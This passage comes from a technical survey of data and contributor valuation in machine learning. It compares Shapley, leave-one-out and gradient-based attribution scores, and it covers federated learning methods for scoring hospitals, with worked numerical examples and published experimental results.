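To compute the LDS, one adds up the scores of each coalition's members and measures the rank correlation between these sums and the coalitions' retrained utilities. Each coalition is one data point, so ten hospitals give up to 252 points from coalitions of five, though the points aren't independent because the coalitions overlap. Attribution researchers usually compute separate scores for each test case, calculate one LDS per case and average them. A federation with one validation set and one utility needs only one LDS.

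For hospitals A, B and C, the coalitions of two give:

| Coalition | Accuracy | Sum of Shapley values | Sum of leave-one-out values |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A, B | 72 | 22 | 4 |
| A, C | 80 | 21 | 12 |
| B, C | 80 | 21 | 12 |

The coalition of A and B has the lowest accuracy but the highest sum of Shapley values. The LDS of the Shapley values is therefore −1, the worst possible, even though the values are exact. The leave-one-out values have an LDS of 1.

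The result reverses when each coalition has only one contributor. A model trained on A or B alone reaches 70 and one trained on C alone reaches 60, so the Shapley values (11, 11 and 10) have an LDS of 1 and the leave-one-out values (2, 2 and 10) have an LDS of −1.

The example is extreme, but it follows from a general rule. When each tested coalition lacks exactly one contributor, its summed score is the total minus that contributor's score, and its utility is the full utility minus that contributor's leave-one-out value. LDS is then the correlation between the scores and the leave-one-out values. When each coalition contains only one contributor, LDS is the correlation between the scores and how well each contributor does alone. At sizes in between, LDS reflects a mix of the two.

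Fixing the coalition size also prevents scores from correlating well just by predicting that larger coalitions have better models, which they generally do. Giving every hospital the same score makes only that prediction, yet over all eight coalitions of A, B and C, including the empty one, it reaches a correlation of 0.96, compared with 0.93 for the Shapley values.

### What LDS loses by adding scores up

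LDS can't capture effects that contributors have only in combination, because it predicts a coalition's utility by summing its members' scores. Heidari and colleagues show this with four groups of data. A model has utility 1 if it is trained on at least one of groups 1 and 2 and at least one of groups 3 and 4, and utility 0 otherwise. The groups play equivalent roles, so each has a Shapley value of 1/4, and every coalition of two has a summed score of 1/2. But four of these six coalitions have utility 1, while {1, 2} and {3, 4} have utility 0. Because the summed scores are all tied, their Spearman correlation with the utilities is undefined, even though the Shapley values are exact.

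Under a second utility, each group adds 1/4 whatever other groups are present, so the Shapley values are also 1/4 each. Groups 1 and 2 can replace each other under the first utility but not under the second. Yet anyone who knows only the individual scores will make the same predictions for both.

Heidari and colleagues also measured how much predictive accuracy is lost by scoring groups individually, using a retraining experiment in which a transformer had to combine relations taught by eight groups. They fitted several kinds of model to predict a coalition's utility from its list of members, and tested them on unseen coalitions of four groups. A kernel regression's predictions had a Spearman correlation of 0.74 with the retrained utilities. When they reduced it to one Shapley value per group and summed the values of each coalition's members, the correlation fell to 0.39. A linear predictor,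 which is already a sum of individual scores, had a correlation of 0.34 before and after the same reduction.

A low LDS may therefore be due to the utility rather than the scores. With enough trained coalitions, a team can check this by fitting additive scores to some of the retrained utilities with linear regression, then calculating the LDS of the fitted scores on the remaining coalitions. This LDS is a rough ceiling for any additive method.

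The ceiling can change during training. In another experiment, Heidari and colleagues trained a model on each of the 256 coalitions of eight groups of arithmetic exercises. The best additive fit left about 22% of the variance in utility unexplained at the end of training, but up to 66% earlier. Two halves of the hardest exercises reinforced each other around the time the model learned the task, and were largely interchangeable by the end.

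### The choice of coalition size

A formula from Heidari and colleagues expresses the leave-one-out, Banzhaf and Shapley values through one function. Suppose each of the other contributors joins independently with probability t, and let g_i(t) be what contributor i adds on average. The leave-one-out value is g_i(1), where everyone else is present, the Banzhaf value is g_i(1/2), and the Shapley value is the average of g_i(t) over all t from 0 to 1.

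Hospital A adds 20 points if B is absent and 2 if B is present, so if each other hospital joins with probability t, A adds g_A(t) = 20 − 18t points on average. Hospital C always adds 10. A therefore ranks above C only when t is less than 5/9. For example, A adds 11 points on average at t = 0.5 and 3.8 at t = 0.9.

Half-size coalitions sit near t = 1/2, so LDS at that size favours scores close to the Banzhaf values. This is a different counterfactual from one hospital leaving the full group. If one of ten hospitals has a twin with the same data, its departure barely affects the full model. But the twin is missing from five out of nine random five-hospital coalitions that include this hospital, and there the hospital's data matter a great deal. A method can predict these coalitions well and still be wrong about a single departure. Each half-size model also has only half the data, so an extra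 dataset may help it more than it would help the full model.

Half-size coalitions are still popular because they give the largest spread in utility between random coalitions if the contributors' effects simply add up. The spread is then proportional to √(α(1 − α)), where α is the share of contributors included. It falls to 60% of its maximum at α = 0.9 and to a fifth at α = 0.99, while the training noise stays roughly the same. Large coalitions therefore need more seeds.

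If ten hospitals want to know how much worse their joint model would be without one of them, they should test the ten coalitions of nine, using paired seeds to reduce noise. If they expect two or three members to leave together, they should test coalitions of seven or eight.

### Removing the top or the bottom and retraining

A removal test checks the scores without computing a correlation. We drop the contributors that a method ranks highest, retrain the model, and measure how much its performance falls. Dropping the lowest-ranked contributors should reduce performance only slightly, or even improve it. This is close to how someone would use the scores to clean a dataset.

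Li and colleagues ran such a test on their full corpus of 232,585 sequences. For each of ten test texts, they ranked the sequences with LoRIF and with LoGRA, removed either the top or the bottom of each ranking (128 sequences, 1%, 10% or 25%), and retrained with three paired seeds. This took 480 runs, plus those on the full data. They measured perplexity, which is lower when the model predicts a text better. Removing the top quarter raised perplexity by 13.1 for LoRIF and 12.7 for LoGRA, and removing the bottom quarter lowered it by 4.2 and 4.1 respectively. When they removed only 128 sequences, the difference between the methods was too small to detect.

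Part of the rise of 13 is unrelated to the ranking because, as Li and colleagues point out, training on a quarter less data for the same number of passes also means a quarter fewer training steps. The two methods can be compared fairly with each other, since both removed the same amount, but not with the full model. A third set of runs with a random quarter removed would have shown how much of the damage comes from having less data. The improvement after removing the bottom quarter is more convincing because it came despite the shorter training.

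Differences between methods can also be large. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) used FTRACE-TREX, a benchmark that tests whether attribution methods can find the training documents that support a given fact. They removed the documents that each method ranked highest and retrained with eight seeds. At the largest removal, the model's accuracy on the facts fell by 30% for EK-FAC, but by only 8% for TRAK and 7% for Grad-Dot. All three methods use gradients, and changing the loss used to compute them increased the drop for TRAK to 40%.

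Removal tests need few retraining runs when there are few contributors. Comparing two methods on ten hospitals by removing the top one, two and three hospitals in each method's ranking, with five seeds, takes at most 30 runs besides those for the full model. But these tests check only the ends of the ranking, so a method that orders the middle hospitals at random can still do well.

The number of groups removed also matters. Heidari and colleagues trained a transformer on coalitions drawn from 24 groups, where three groups taught each relation that a question needed. They fitted ten predictors of utility, one of which used only the size of the coalition. When a single group was removed, this predictor had an error of 0.556, and the best of the ten had 0.555. When all three groups that taught a relation were removed, the errors were 3.7 and 1.4. Removing one group took away nothing that the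 other two didn't also teach, so single removals couldn't distinguish a predictor that accounted for which groups were present from one that didn't.

### Why a method can pass one check and fail another

The hospitals A, B and C show how far the checks can diverge when there is no noise and no approximation error:

| Check | Exact Shapley values | Exact leave-one-out values |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Correlation with reference Shapley values | 1 | −1 |
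| LDS, coalitions of one | 1 | −1 |
| LDS, coalitions of two | −1 | 1 |
| Points lost after removing the top one | 2 | 10 |
| Points lost after removing the top two | 22 | 12 |

The Shapley values rank A and B highest, although either can stand in for the other. The leave-one-out values rank C highest, which makes them better for choosing one hospital to remove and worse for choosing two. Both columns are correct, so a method that does poorly on one check may still accurately estimate a different quantity.

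The same problem affects tests that use a known answer in place of retraining. Yu and colleagues fine-tuned a language model on invented facts, so they knew which documents had taught it each fact, and measured how many of these documents a method ranked at the top. TRAK found about 90% of them when each fact had one document, and fewer than 10% when each had fifty. This is a failure if the aim is to find the sources. But removing one of fifty documents that teach the same fact should change very little, so even a perfect estimate of leave-one-out values would give each document a score near zero.

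Real methods change places between checks as well. Li, Le and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Weight Parameters for Training Data Attribution*, compared four attribution methods on GPT-2-small, both by LDS and by a *tail-patch score*. For the tail-patch score, they took the 128 sequences that a method ranked highest for a test text, gave the finished model one more training step on them, and measured how much more probable the test text became. No retraining is necessary. Before any of the reweighting that the paper proposes, the results, in percent, were:

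| Method | LDS | Tail-patch score |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EK-FAC | 15.1 | 5.5 |
| TRAK | 12.7 | 7.8 |
| LoGRA | 11.4 | 6.3 |
| TracIn | 6.3 | 4.7 |

EK-FAC ranks first by LDS but third by the tail-patch score. This is probably because LDS adds up the scores of more than 100,000 sequences per coalition, so errors in individual scores can cancel and the top 128 sequences have little effect, while the tail-patch score depends only on those 128. In *LoRIF*, Li and colleagues found that the two scores mostly rise together across methods and settings, and they used the tail-patch score for models with 7 and 70 billion parameters, where retraining on many subsets was infeasible. The EK-FAC result suggests that the tail-patch score can't reliably identify which of several methods with similar performance would best predict the results of retraining.

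## Scoring contributors from the updates of one federated run

In a federation, the hospitals would have to do every training run needed for a retrained reference. But the server receives a separate model update from each hospital in each round, which ordinary pooled training doesn't produce, and most scores in federated learning are computed from these updates. The server combines the updates to estimate the model that each coalition of hospitals would have trained, tests the estimated models, and puts the results into the Shapley formula, so the hospitals do no extra training.

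### Rebuilding a coalition's model

Let M be the joint model at the start of a round. Contributor i's *update*, Δ_i, is the difference between the model it sends back and M, and the next joint model is M plus the record-weighted average of all updates. To estimate what coalition S would have produced, the server averages over the members of S only:

$$M_S = M + \sum_{i \in S} \frac{|D_i|}{|D_S|}\,\Delta_i$$

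Here |D_i| is the number of records that contributor i holds, and |D_S| is the coalition's total. If hospital A has 3,000 records and B has 1,000, the rebuilt model for the pair is M plus three quarters of A's update and one quarter of B's. Rebuilding is only addition, so nearly all the computing time goes to testing the rebuilt models. *GTG-Shapley* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2021) reports that testing took about 98.5% of the calculation time for ten contributors and a digit classifier.

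*Profit Allocation for Federated Learning* (Song, Tong and Wei, 2019) introduced two versions of this shortcut to estimate what it calls the contribution index, the Shapley value with contributors as the players. After training, the *one-round* version adds up each contributor's updates over the whole run, rebuilds every coalition's final model from these totals, and calculates one set of Shapley values. The *multi-round* version rebuilds the coalitions' models in every round, starting from that round's joint model, and adds up each contributor's Shapley values across rounds. For ten hospitals and 100 rounds, the one-round version tests 1,023 models and the multi-round version tests 102,300.

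Papers use the names of the two methods inconsistently. *On the Volatility of Shapley-Based Contribution Metrics in Federated Learning* (2024) uses "One-Round Reconstruction" for the method that scores every round, which Song and colleagues call multi-round. This method is the more widely used of the two, and *FedRandom* (2026) still studies it. One advantage is that each round has its own scores, so a federation that trains indefinitely can pay its members at intervals.

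### Why a rebuilt model differs from a retrained one

A toy example shows how the one-round version goes wrong. Suppose the model is a single number that starts at 0. Hospitals A and B have the same number of records, but A's data fit best at 4 and B's at 8. Each round of local training moves a hospital's copy halfway to its own best value. In the first round, A's update is +2 and B's is +4, so the joint model moves to 3. In the second, the updates are +0.5 and +2.5, so the joint model moves to 4.5. It eventually settles at 6.

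From the third round on, A's update is negative, because A keeps pulling the joint model back towards 4. After ten rounds A's updates add up to about −4, so the model rebuilt for A alone is at −4, whereas a model A had trained alone would be at 4. For B alone, the rebuilt model is at 16 and the real one would be at 8. Each update made sense given the joint model at the time, but A would not have made most of its updates in a run without B.

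The multi-round version prevents this build-up because every round starts again from the real joint model. In the tenth round, A's rebuilt model is at about 5, which is much closer to 4. But B still influences it, because it comes from nine rounds with B and one without.

The multi-round scores also keep changing after the model has stopped improving. Suppose a model at 7 does best on the test cases, and the utility is minus the squared distance from 7. With the joint model at 6, a further round gives A a Shapley value of −2 and B a value of +2, although the model does not move. Twenty unnecessary rounds would lower A's total by 40 and raise B's by 40, while the entire training run raises utility by only 48.

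Real hospitals rarely need such different models, so the example exaggerates both problems. In practice the one-round version seems to be worse. Liu and colleagues compared four variants of their method on ten contributors with handwritten digits, dividing or corrupting the data in five ways. Calculating scores once at the end was usually two to three times as fast as doing the same calculation in every round, but it was the least accurate of the four variants in all five settings.

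### Contributors who sit out a round

Federations with many members usually train with only some of them in each round. The server then has no updates from the rest, so it can't rebuild the model of any coalition that includes them. Wang and colleagues' *federated Shapley value* uses the Shapley formula to divide each round's gain among the contributors chosen for that round, and gives everyone else zero. A contributor's final score is the sum of its scores over all rounds.

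The scores still add up to the total gain. If accuracy goes from 50 to 68, 76 and 82 over three rounds, the contributors chosen in those rounds share 18, 8 and 6 points respectively, or 32 in all. But this favours contributors chosen early, when there is more to gain. Wang and colleagues noticed this in their experiments and tried a variant that first scales each round's scores to a common size, which was much better at separating contributors with mislabelled data from the others. However, the scaled scores no longer add up to the total gain, so the variant is better suited to finding bad data than to dividing money.

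Wang and colleagues ran experiments with 100 contributors, ten of whom took part in each round. In one test, twenty contributors had some wrong labels, and the researchers measured how quickly they could find them by inspecting the lowest scores first. The federated Shapley value did about as well as a federated version of leave-one-out when all contributors had similar data, and better when each contributor had images of only a few kinds. In another test, they dropped the lowest-scoring participants from each round and trained again. When the data were dissimilar and they dropped only a few participants, using leave-one-out scores gave the more accurate model. They suspected that the contributors chosen least often had misleadingly low scores. They didn't compare any scores with Shapley values from retrained models.

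Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021), in *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, measured how much a contributor's score depends on the luck of being chosen. They gave two of ten contributors identical data, trained a digit classifier for ten rounds with three random contributors in each, and repeated this 50 times. In 65% of the runs, the lower of the two contributors' scores was less than half the higher one. This is unsurprising, because the server has a 47% chance of choosing exactly one of the two in any given round. Their scores are equal on average over many runs, but a federation normally trains its model once.

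Whether it is fair to give a hospital zero for a round it wasn't drawn for depends on what the score should measure. The hospital didn't change the model in that round, so zero is a defensible score for its effect on the released model. It's a bad score for the quality of its data, since the hospital didn't control whether it was drawn.

Fan and colleagues' repair, the *completed federated Shapley value*, estimates the missing utilities. The utilities form a table with one row for each round and one column for each coalition. With ten contributors, the table has 1,024 columns, and a round with three participants fills in only 8 of them. The method assumes that the full table is *low rank*, meaning that each round t has a short list of numbers w_t, each coalition S has a short list h_S, and the entry for t and S is the sum of the products of the matching numbers. It fits these lists to the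 known entries, with a penalty on large numbers, and uses them to fill in the rest. It then applies the Shapley formula to all ten contributors in every round.

The assumption is plausible because coalitions with similar data should have similar utilities, and a coalition's utility shouldn't change much from one round to the next. Fan and colleagues proved that the table is approximately low-rank for certain smooth, convex losses, and found the same pattern in neural networks, which the proof doesn't cover. The method also needs one round in which every contributor takes part, which uses as much communication as four ordinary rounds with three contributors each.

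A round with three participants gives no utility for a coalition of four or more, so 848 of the 1,024 coalitions have only one known utility, from the full round. The best fit for any other round is then that utility multiplied by a factor that depends on the round and is the same for all 848. The completed scores therefore compare large coalitions almost entirely by their results in the full round. If that is the first round, those results come from a model that has barely begun to learn.

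In Fan and colleagues' tests, completion brought the twins' scores closer together on all four datasets. For other comparisons, their "ground truth" was the same score calculated from a full table, which they built by having all ten contributors compute updates in every round. Those comparisons test how well the method fills in the table, not whether rebuilt coalitions resemble retrained ones.

*Contribution Evaluation of Heterogeneous Participants in Federated Learning via Prototypical Representations* (2024) applies the same repair to a smaller table, which has entries for each round, participant and class of data but none for coalitions.

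### Testing fewer rebuilt models

Even without retraining, scoring ten contributors exactly takes 1,023 tests per round, and scoring twenty takes more than a million. Wang and colleagues reduced the number by sampling joining orders at random. Liu and colleagues' method, GTG-Shapley, also skips tests that probably don't matter.

One rule skips a round, and gives everyone zero for it, if the joint model's utility changed by less than a set threshold. Another stops testing a joining order once the utility of the contributors who have joined is within a threshold of the full group's, and gives zero to everybody who hasn't joined yet. Liu and colleagues also rotate the contributors through the first places of the sampled orders, because whoever joins first usually gets the most credit and a small random sample may put some contributors there too rarely.

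For hospitals A, B and C, a threshold of 3 points skips the last step of the order A, C, B. Accuracy is already 80 after A and C join, and the full group reaches 82, so B gets 0 instead of 2. Averaged over all six orders, the scores of A and B fall from 11 to 10.3, and C's stays at 10. A threshold of 11 also stops the order A, B, C at 72, so C gets 0 there instead of 10. C's score then falls to 6.7, while A's and B's stay at 10.3. Stopping early lowers scores most for contributors like C, who still add accuracy after most of the others have joined.

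Skipping rounds saves time and also removes the late rounds in which the joint model no longer changes but the multi-round scores keep drifting, as in the toy example. This may be why the rule made scores more accurate in three of Liu and colleagues' five data settings and left them about equally accurate in the other two.

Another way to reduce the number of tests is *Owen sampling*, named after the game theorist Guillermo Owen. The Shapley value is the average, over t from 0 to 1, of g_i(t), which is what contributor i adds on average when each of the others joins with probability t. Owen sampling estimates it from random coalitions drawn at a few values of t. Because the method still estimates the same quantity, it can't correct errors in the rebuilt models.

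### Evidence on the rebuilt scores

Liu and colleagues compared GTG-Shapley with Shapley values from models retrained on every coalition. The Euclidean distance between the two sets of ten scores was below 0.01 in all five settings except the one in which contributors had different mixes of digits. When contributors had equal amounts of similar data, GTG-Shapley was 7.4 times as fast as its best competitor.

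A distance of 0.01 is small. A digit classifier can gain at most about 0.9 in accuracy over guessing, so ten contributors get about 0.09 each, and the typical error per score is around 0.003. That would be accurate enough for dividing money, but the ranking could still be wrong, because the true differences between contributors with nearly identical data may be smaller than 0.003.

An independent comparison by Chen, Li and colleagues (2024), *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, is less favourable. They divided tabular datasets, such as census and bank records, among eight contributors, trained small neural networks, and then removed contributors in order, starting with the highest score. Removing the contributors that GTG-Shapley or the multi-round method ranked highest did less damage than removing those that retrained Shapley values ranked highest. The gap was clearest when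 contributors had similar data in different amounts. They left out the one-round version because its errors accumulate.

A plausible explanation for the weak result on unequal amounts is that the multi-round method overrates hospitals with very few records. Such a hospital can't train a good model by itself, so a retrained reference gives it a low utility. In the multi-round method, however, it starts every round from a model that everyone has trained, and adding its single update to a good model leaves a fairly good model. Chen and colleagues give a more general reason, that these scores depend on the joint model's performance and may not reflect what a coalition could do alone.

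The two studies also used different checks. Liu and colleagues measured the distance over all ten scores. A method with small errors in every score can still rank the wrong hospital first, which a removal test would penalise.

### When the server sees only the sum

All the methods so far require the server to see each contributor's update, which can defeat the purpose of federated learning. An attacker who has a single hospital's update can sometimes work out details of the records used to compute it. Many federations therefore use *secure aggregation*, in which the server learns the sum of the updates but not the individual ones.

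Each hospital can hide its update behind random numbers that cancel when the server adds the updates together. Suppose the updates of hospitals A, B and C are 3, 5 and 4. A and B secretly agree on the number 17, which A adds and B subtracts. A and C agree on −6, which A adds and C subtracts, and B and C agree on 9, which B adds and C subtracts. The server receives 14, −3 and 1. It learns nothing about any one hospital from these numbers, but they add up to 12, the correct sum. Real protocols do this for every weight in the model and can recover the sum if a hospital drops out.

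The protection is weaker when the server draws a new random group each round, because each round reveals the sum for a different group. *Securing Secure Aggregation* (2021) simulated 40 users, with eight taking part in each round. Once the model had nearly stopped changing, about 40 rounds of sums were enough to reconstruct every user's model with very small error.

With secure aggregation and full participation, the server has only two models from each round, the one before it and the one after it. Hospital i also has its own update. Adding this to the old model gives the coalition of i alone, and subtracting it from the new model gives everybody except i. Including the old and new models themselves, n hospitals give 2n + 2 coalitions. That is all eight coalitions for three hospitals, but only 22 out of 1,024 for ten. Leave-one-out was the usual score in this setting, and each hospital has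 to calculate its own.

Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, introduced two scores that use all 2n + 2 coalitions. The first, *Fair-Private*, averages what a hospital adds when it joins first and what it adds when it joins last:

$$\alpha_i = \tfrac12\Bigl(\bigl[v(\{i\}) - v(\emptyset)\bigr] + \bigl[v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})\bigr]\Bigr)$$

It then scales these averages so that they add up to the total utility. The averages are (20 + 2)/2 = 11 for hospital A, 11 for B and (10 + 10)/2 = 10 for C. They already add up to the gain of 32, so they are also the Fair-Private scores.

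These are exactly the Shapley values, but only because of the numbers in the example. Fair-Private ignores what a hospital adds when it joins in the middle. A adds 2 points when it joins after B and 20 when it joins after C, which happens to average 11 too. If A and C together reached 74 instead of 80, the Shapley values would be 10, 13 and 9, and Fair-Private would give 10.1, 12.8 and 9.1.

The scaling step ensures that the scores add up to the total gain, but it makes them nonlinear, so a hospital can't add its scores for individual test patients to get its score for the whole test set. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues state that no score can be linear, add up to the total gain and work under secure aggregation at the same time.

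The second score, *Everybody-Else*, addresses hospitals' incentive to exaggerate. In Fair-Private, as in leave-one-out, each hospital reports the numbers that determine its own score. Everybody-Else instead calculates hospital i's score from the reports of all the other hospitals. Each other hospital j reports how far the full group beats j alone, and how far the group without j beats the starting model. Both numbers measure what the hospitals other than j achieve, and i is the only hospital in that group for every j.

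For A, the reports from B are 82 − 70 = 12 and 80 − 50 = 30, and those from C are 82 − 60 = 22 and 72 − 50 = 22. They sum to 86, and halving that and dividing by (n − 1)² = 4 gives A a score of 10.75. B also gets 10.75 and C gets 84/8 = 10.5, so the three scores again add up to 32.

The scores are much closer together than under Fair-Private, and this is a general property. If G is the total gain and all reports are honest, the Everybody-Else score before scaling is

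$$\frac{(n-1)\,G - \sum_{j \neq i} \alpha_j}{(n-1)^2}$$

which equals a constant plus α_i/(n − 1)². The two scores therefore always produce the same ranking, but Everybody-Else shrinks the gaps by a factor of 4 for three hospitals and 81 for ten. Suppose one of ten hospitals has half of the gain under Fair-Private, another has none, and no scaling is necessary. Under Everybody-Else the first gets 10.5% and the second 9.9%. A federation that paid by this score might as well pay everyone the same.

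Jaramillo Velez and colleagues acknowledge that a contributor who adds nothing still gets a positive score, but consider this a minor drawback given the protection against self-serving reports. A hospital can still lower the others' scores by misreporting, which matters once money is involved. The paper doesn't discuss the flattening of the scores. Its measure of distance between scores tends to hide the flattening, because it first subtracts each method's lowest score and then divides by the mean, which spreads nearly equal scores apart again.

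### The February 2026 comparison with retraining

*Beyond Leave-One-Out* includes a test against Shapley values from full retraining. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues divided each of four image collections among nine contributors with different mixes of classes. Three collections were medical (skin lesions, brain scans and tissue samples that may contain cancer), and the fourth was CIFAR10, a standard set of small photographs. For the reference, every coalition trained its own federated model from scratch, which means 511 models per division. They computed the three scores that work under secure aggregation from the tenth round only, and repeated everything ten times. The average Spearman correlations with the retrained Shapley values were:

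| Dataset | Multi-round Shapley | Fair-Private | Everybody-Else | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Skin lesions | 0.990 | 0.861 | 0.867 | 0.741 |
| Brain scans | 0.982 | 0.975 | 0.971 | 0.517 |
| Tissue samples | 0.966 | 0.837 | 0.837 | 0.749 |
| CIFAR10 | 0.996 | 0.831 | 0.841 | 0.483 |

With nine contributors, swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers the correlation from 1 to 0.983. The multi-round method was therefore wrong by about two such swaps at worst. Placing one contributor four places from where it belongs, with the others in the right order, gives a correlation of 0.83. An error of that size could easily move a hospital from the top group to the middle.

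The multi-round column is the best evidence so far that rebuilt coalitions can replace retrained ones, at least for ranking contributors. Chen and colleagues found the method weakest when contributors differed only in how much data they had, whereas the contributors here differed in the classes of images they held, which may explain why the two results seem to conflict.

Fair-Private and Everybody-Else have almost the same correlations. By the algebra, these should be identical when reports are honest, so the small differences must come from something other than the definitions, such as separate runs. Both methods are clearly better than leave-one-out in every row. The advantage comes entirely from one-member coalitions, which leave-one-out doesn't use.

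Another score that works under secure aggregation is the *cosine similarity* between a contributor's model and the joint model, which measures how closely the two point in the same direction. It correlated poorly with the multi-round Shapley values, with correlations between 0.00 and 0.21 on the four collections. A contributor with unusual data can be very useful precisely because its model points in a different direction. Chen and colleagues had more success using cosine similarity as the utility of whole coalitions in the Shapley formula. It was a good substitute for accuracy when no test set was available, as long as nobody had flipped labels.

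Jaramillo Velez and colleagues then varied the number of contributors and how alike their data were. For these tests the reference was the multi-round Shapley value, because retraining 15 contributors would take 32,767 models per division. The ranges of the Spearman correlation over the four collections were:

| Setting | Fair-Private | Leave-one-out |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 6 contributors | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.74 to 0.93 |
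| 15 contributors | 0.84 to 0.87 | 0.43 to 0.68 |
| 9 contributors, very different class mixes | 0.94 to 0.98 | 0.76 to 0.88 |
| 9 contributors, fairly similar class mixes | 0.82 to 0.93 | 0.53 to 0.82 |

Everybody-Else again closely matched Fair-Private. The decline with more contributors occurs because the hospitals can calculate 14 of 64 coalitions when there are six hospitals, but only 32 of 32,768 when there are 15. When the data are alike, the contributors' true values are close together, so a small error can change their order.

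On CIFAR10, Fair-Private's scores also matched the multi-round values better when calculated from later rounds. The correlation was 0.79 for the fifth round, 0.90 for the tenth and 0.97 for the fifteenth. A federation could add up scores from every round, which would also give credit for the early rounds, but these experiments didn't test that.

In the experiments, every contributor took part in every round, and all had the same test set, with equal numbers of cases from each class, so that each could test its own two coalitions. Hospitals that want to use either score must also meet these two conditions. Those that can't share patient records would first have to find or create such a test set. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues suggest generating artificial cases, but the score would then also depend on how realistic those cases are.

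## Scoring contributors from gradients

Pooled training produces no hospital updates to score, but whoever runs it can compute a *gradient* for each record. For every weight in the model, the gradient gives the rate at which the record's loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Training moves the weights against the gradient to lower the loss. If a record's gradient points in a similar direction to a test case's gradient, a step that lowers the loss on the record also lowers it on the test case.

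The usual measure of this agreement is the *dot product* of the two gradients, which is the sum of their entry-by-entry products. Influence functions, EK-FAC, LoGRA, TRAK, TracIn and In-Run Data Shapley all start from it. Some correct it for the curvature of the training loss at the finished model, and others add it up over the training steps.

### Influence functions

An *influence function* estimates how much the test loss would rise if someone removed a record and retrained the model. Statisticians developed it in the 1970s to see how far an estimate depends on single observations, and Koh and Liang applied it to neural networks in 2017. The score of record i is

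$$\text{score}_i = \nabla f(\theta)^\top\, H^{-1}\, \nabla \ell_i(\theta)$$

Here θ is the trained weights, ℓ_i is the loss on record i, and f is the loss on the test cases. H is the *Hessian*, the matrix of second derivatives of the total training loss, which describes how sharply that loss curves in each direction. A positive score means the record helped.

The formula is easiest to follow from right to left. At the end of training, the gradients of all the records cancel. Removing record i leaves the remaining gradients unbalanced, so the weights shift until they cancel again. Multiplying record i's gradient by H⁻¹ gives this shift, which is large in directions where the loss is nearly flat and small where it curves sharply. Multiplying the shift by the test gradient converts it into a change in test loss.

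A toy model stores one number per disease, its confidence when given a case of that disease. The right answer is always 1. The training loss is the sum of half the squared distance from 1 for each record, plus a penalty equal to the squared confidence, which pulls the confidence towards 0. With n records of a disease, the trained confidence is n/(n + 2), so eight records give 0.8. Each record then has a gradient of 0.8 − 1 = −0.2, and the loss has curvature 8 + 2 = 10. The formula predicts that removing one record lowers the confidence by 0.2/10 = 0.02. Retraining on seven records gives 7/9, a drop of about 0.022.

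The estimate is good because one record in eight is a small change and the loss has a single smooth minimum. Neural networks do not meet these conditions well. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) note in *Under the Influence* that a network's loss is often flat or curves downwards in some directions, in which case H has no usable inverse, and that developers rarely train until the loss reaches a minimum.

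The standard fix is to replace H with G + λI. G is the *Gauss–Newton matrix*, an approximation of the Hessian with no negative curvature, and the *damping* term λI adds the same curvature in every direction. This makes the formula computable but changes what it estimates. With very large damping, the score is close to a constant times the dot product of the gradients, which no longer approximates leave-one-out retraining.

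### Affording the curvature

The Hessian of GPT-2-small would have about 15 quadrillion entries. *EK-FAC* avoids building it. Heo, Rosser and Kim (2026), in *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection*, describe how it works:

1. Treat each layer separately and ignore the curvature between layers.
2. For each layer, average two small matrices over the data. One records how the layer's inputs vary together, and the other does the same for the loss gradients at its outputs.
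3. Multiply every entry of one matrix by the whole of the other (a *Kronecker product*), and use the result as the layer's curvature. Its principal directions follow directly from those of the two small matrices.
4. Project real gradients onto these directions and use their average squared size along each direction as the corrected curvature.

A layer with 768 inputs and 3,072 outputs has 2.4 million weights, so its full curvature matrix would have 5.6 trillion entries. The two small matrices have 10 million entries in total. *K-FAC* is the same method without step 4.

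*LoGRA* makes the gradients shorter. A token's gradient in a linear layer is the product of the layer's input and the loss gradient at the layer's output. LoGRA projects both onto a few directions, so it never has to form the full gradient. The curvature matrix of the shortened gradients is also small enough to invert. Shortened gradients take less storage too. According to Heo, Rosser and Kim, one unprojected gradient takes 162 megabytes for GPT-2 and 16 gigabytes for a model with 8 billion weights, both in half precision.

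*TRAK* combines random projection with a different measure of success, the *log-odds* of the right answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the model gives to that answer. Near the trained weights, it treats the network as a linear model whose inputs are the projected gradients, and it builds the curvature matrix from those gradients. People often average TRAK scores over several separately trained models, which adds back some of the computation TRAK saves.

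*DAUNCE* (Pan, Ye and colleagues, 2025) points out that influence functions and TRAK have the same form, a gradient times an inverted matrix times another gradient, and that projection always discards information. This fits the earlier LDS ranking on GPT-2-small, where EK-FAC, which uses full gradients, came first and TracIn, which has no curvature correction, came last.

### Adding up scores during training

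TracIn uses models saved during training. For each one, it multiplies the dot product of the record's gradient and the test gradient by the *learning rate*, which sets the size of the training steps, then adds up the results. It doesn't require training the model to a minimum of the loss or inverting a matrix. The ideal version adds a term for every training step and counts a record only at steps whose batch contained it.

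*Data Shapley in One Training Run* (Wang, Mittal and colleagues, 2024) uses the same information to compute Shapley values. Its method, *In-Run Data Shapley*, resembles the multi-round score in federated learning, but the players are the records in a batch instead of the hospitals in a round. The utility of a subset of the batch is how much the test loss would have fallen if that step had used only the subset. Each record's score is the sum of its Shapley values over all the steps.

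Testing every subset of every batch would be hopeless, but one training step changes the model so little that a simple approximation of the loss is accurate. If the approximation treats the test loss as a straight line, the Shapley value of a record at one step is the learning rate times the dot product, which is exactly the ideal TracIn score. A quadratic approximation adds a term for the other records in the batch:

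$$\phi_i = \eta\,\nabla f\cdot\nabla \ell_i \;-\; \frac{\eta^2}{2}\,\nabla \ell_i^\top H_f \sum_{j \in \text{batch}} \nabla \ell_j$$

Here η is the learning rate and H_f is the curvature of the test loss. A positive value means a lower test loss.

Suppose a model is a single number, currently 0, and the test loss is half the squared distance from 2. Hospitals A and B each have a record with gradient −1 in the batch, and the learning rate is 1. The step moves the model to 2, and the test loss falls from 2 to 0. The straight-line formula gives each record 2 points, for a total of 4, which is twice the fall in loss. The extra term subtracts 1 from each, so each record gets 1 point and the total matches the fall. When a batch holds many similar records, this term divides the credit among them.

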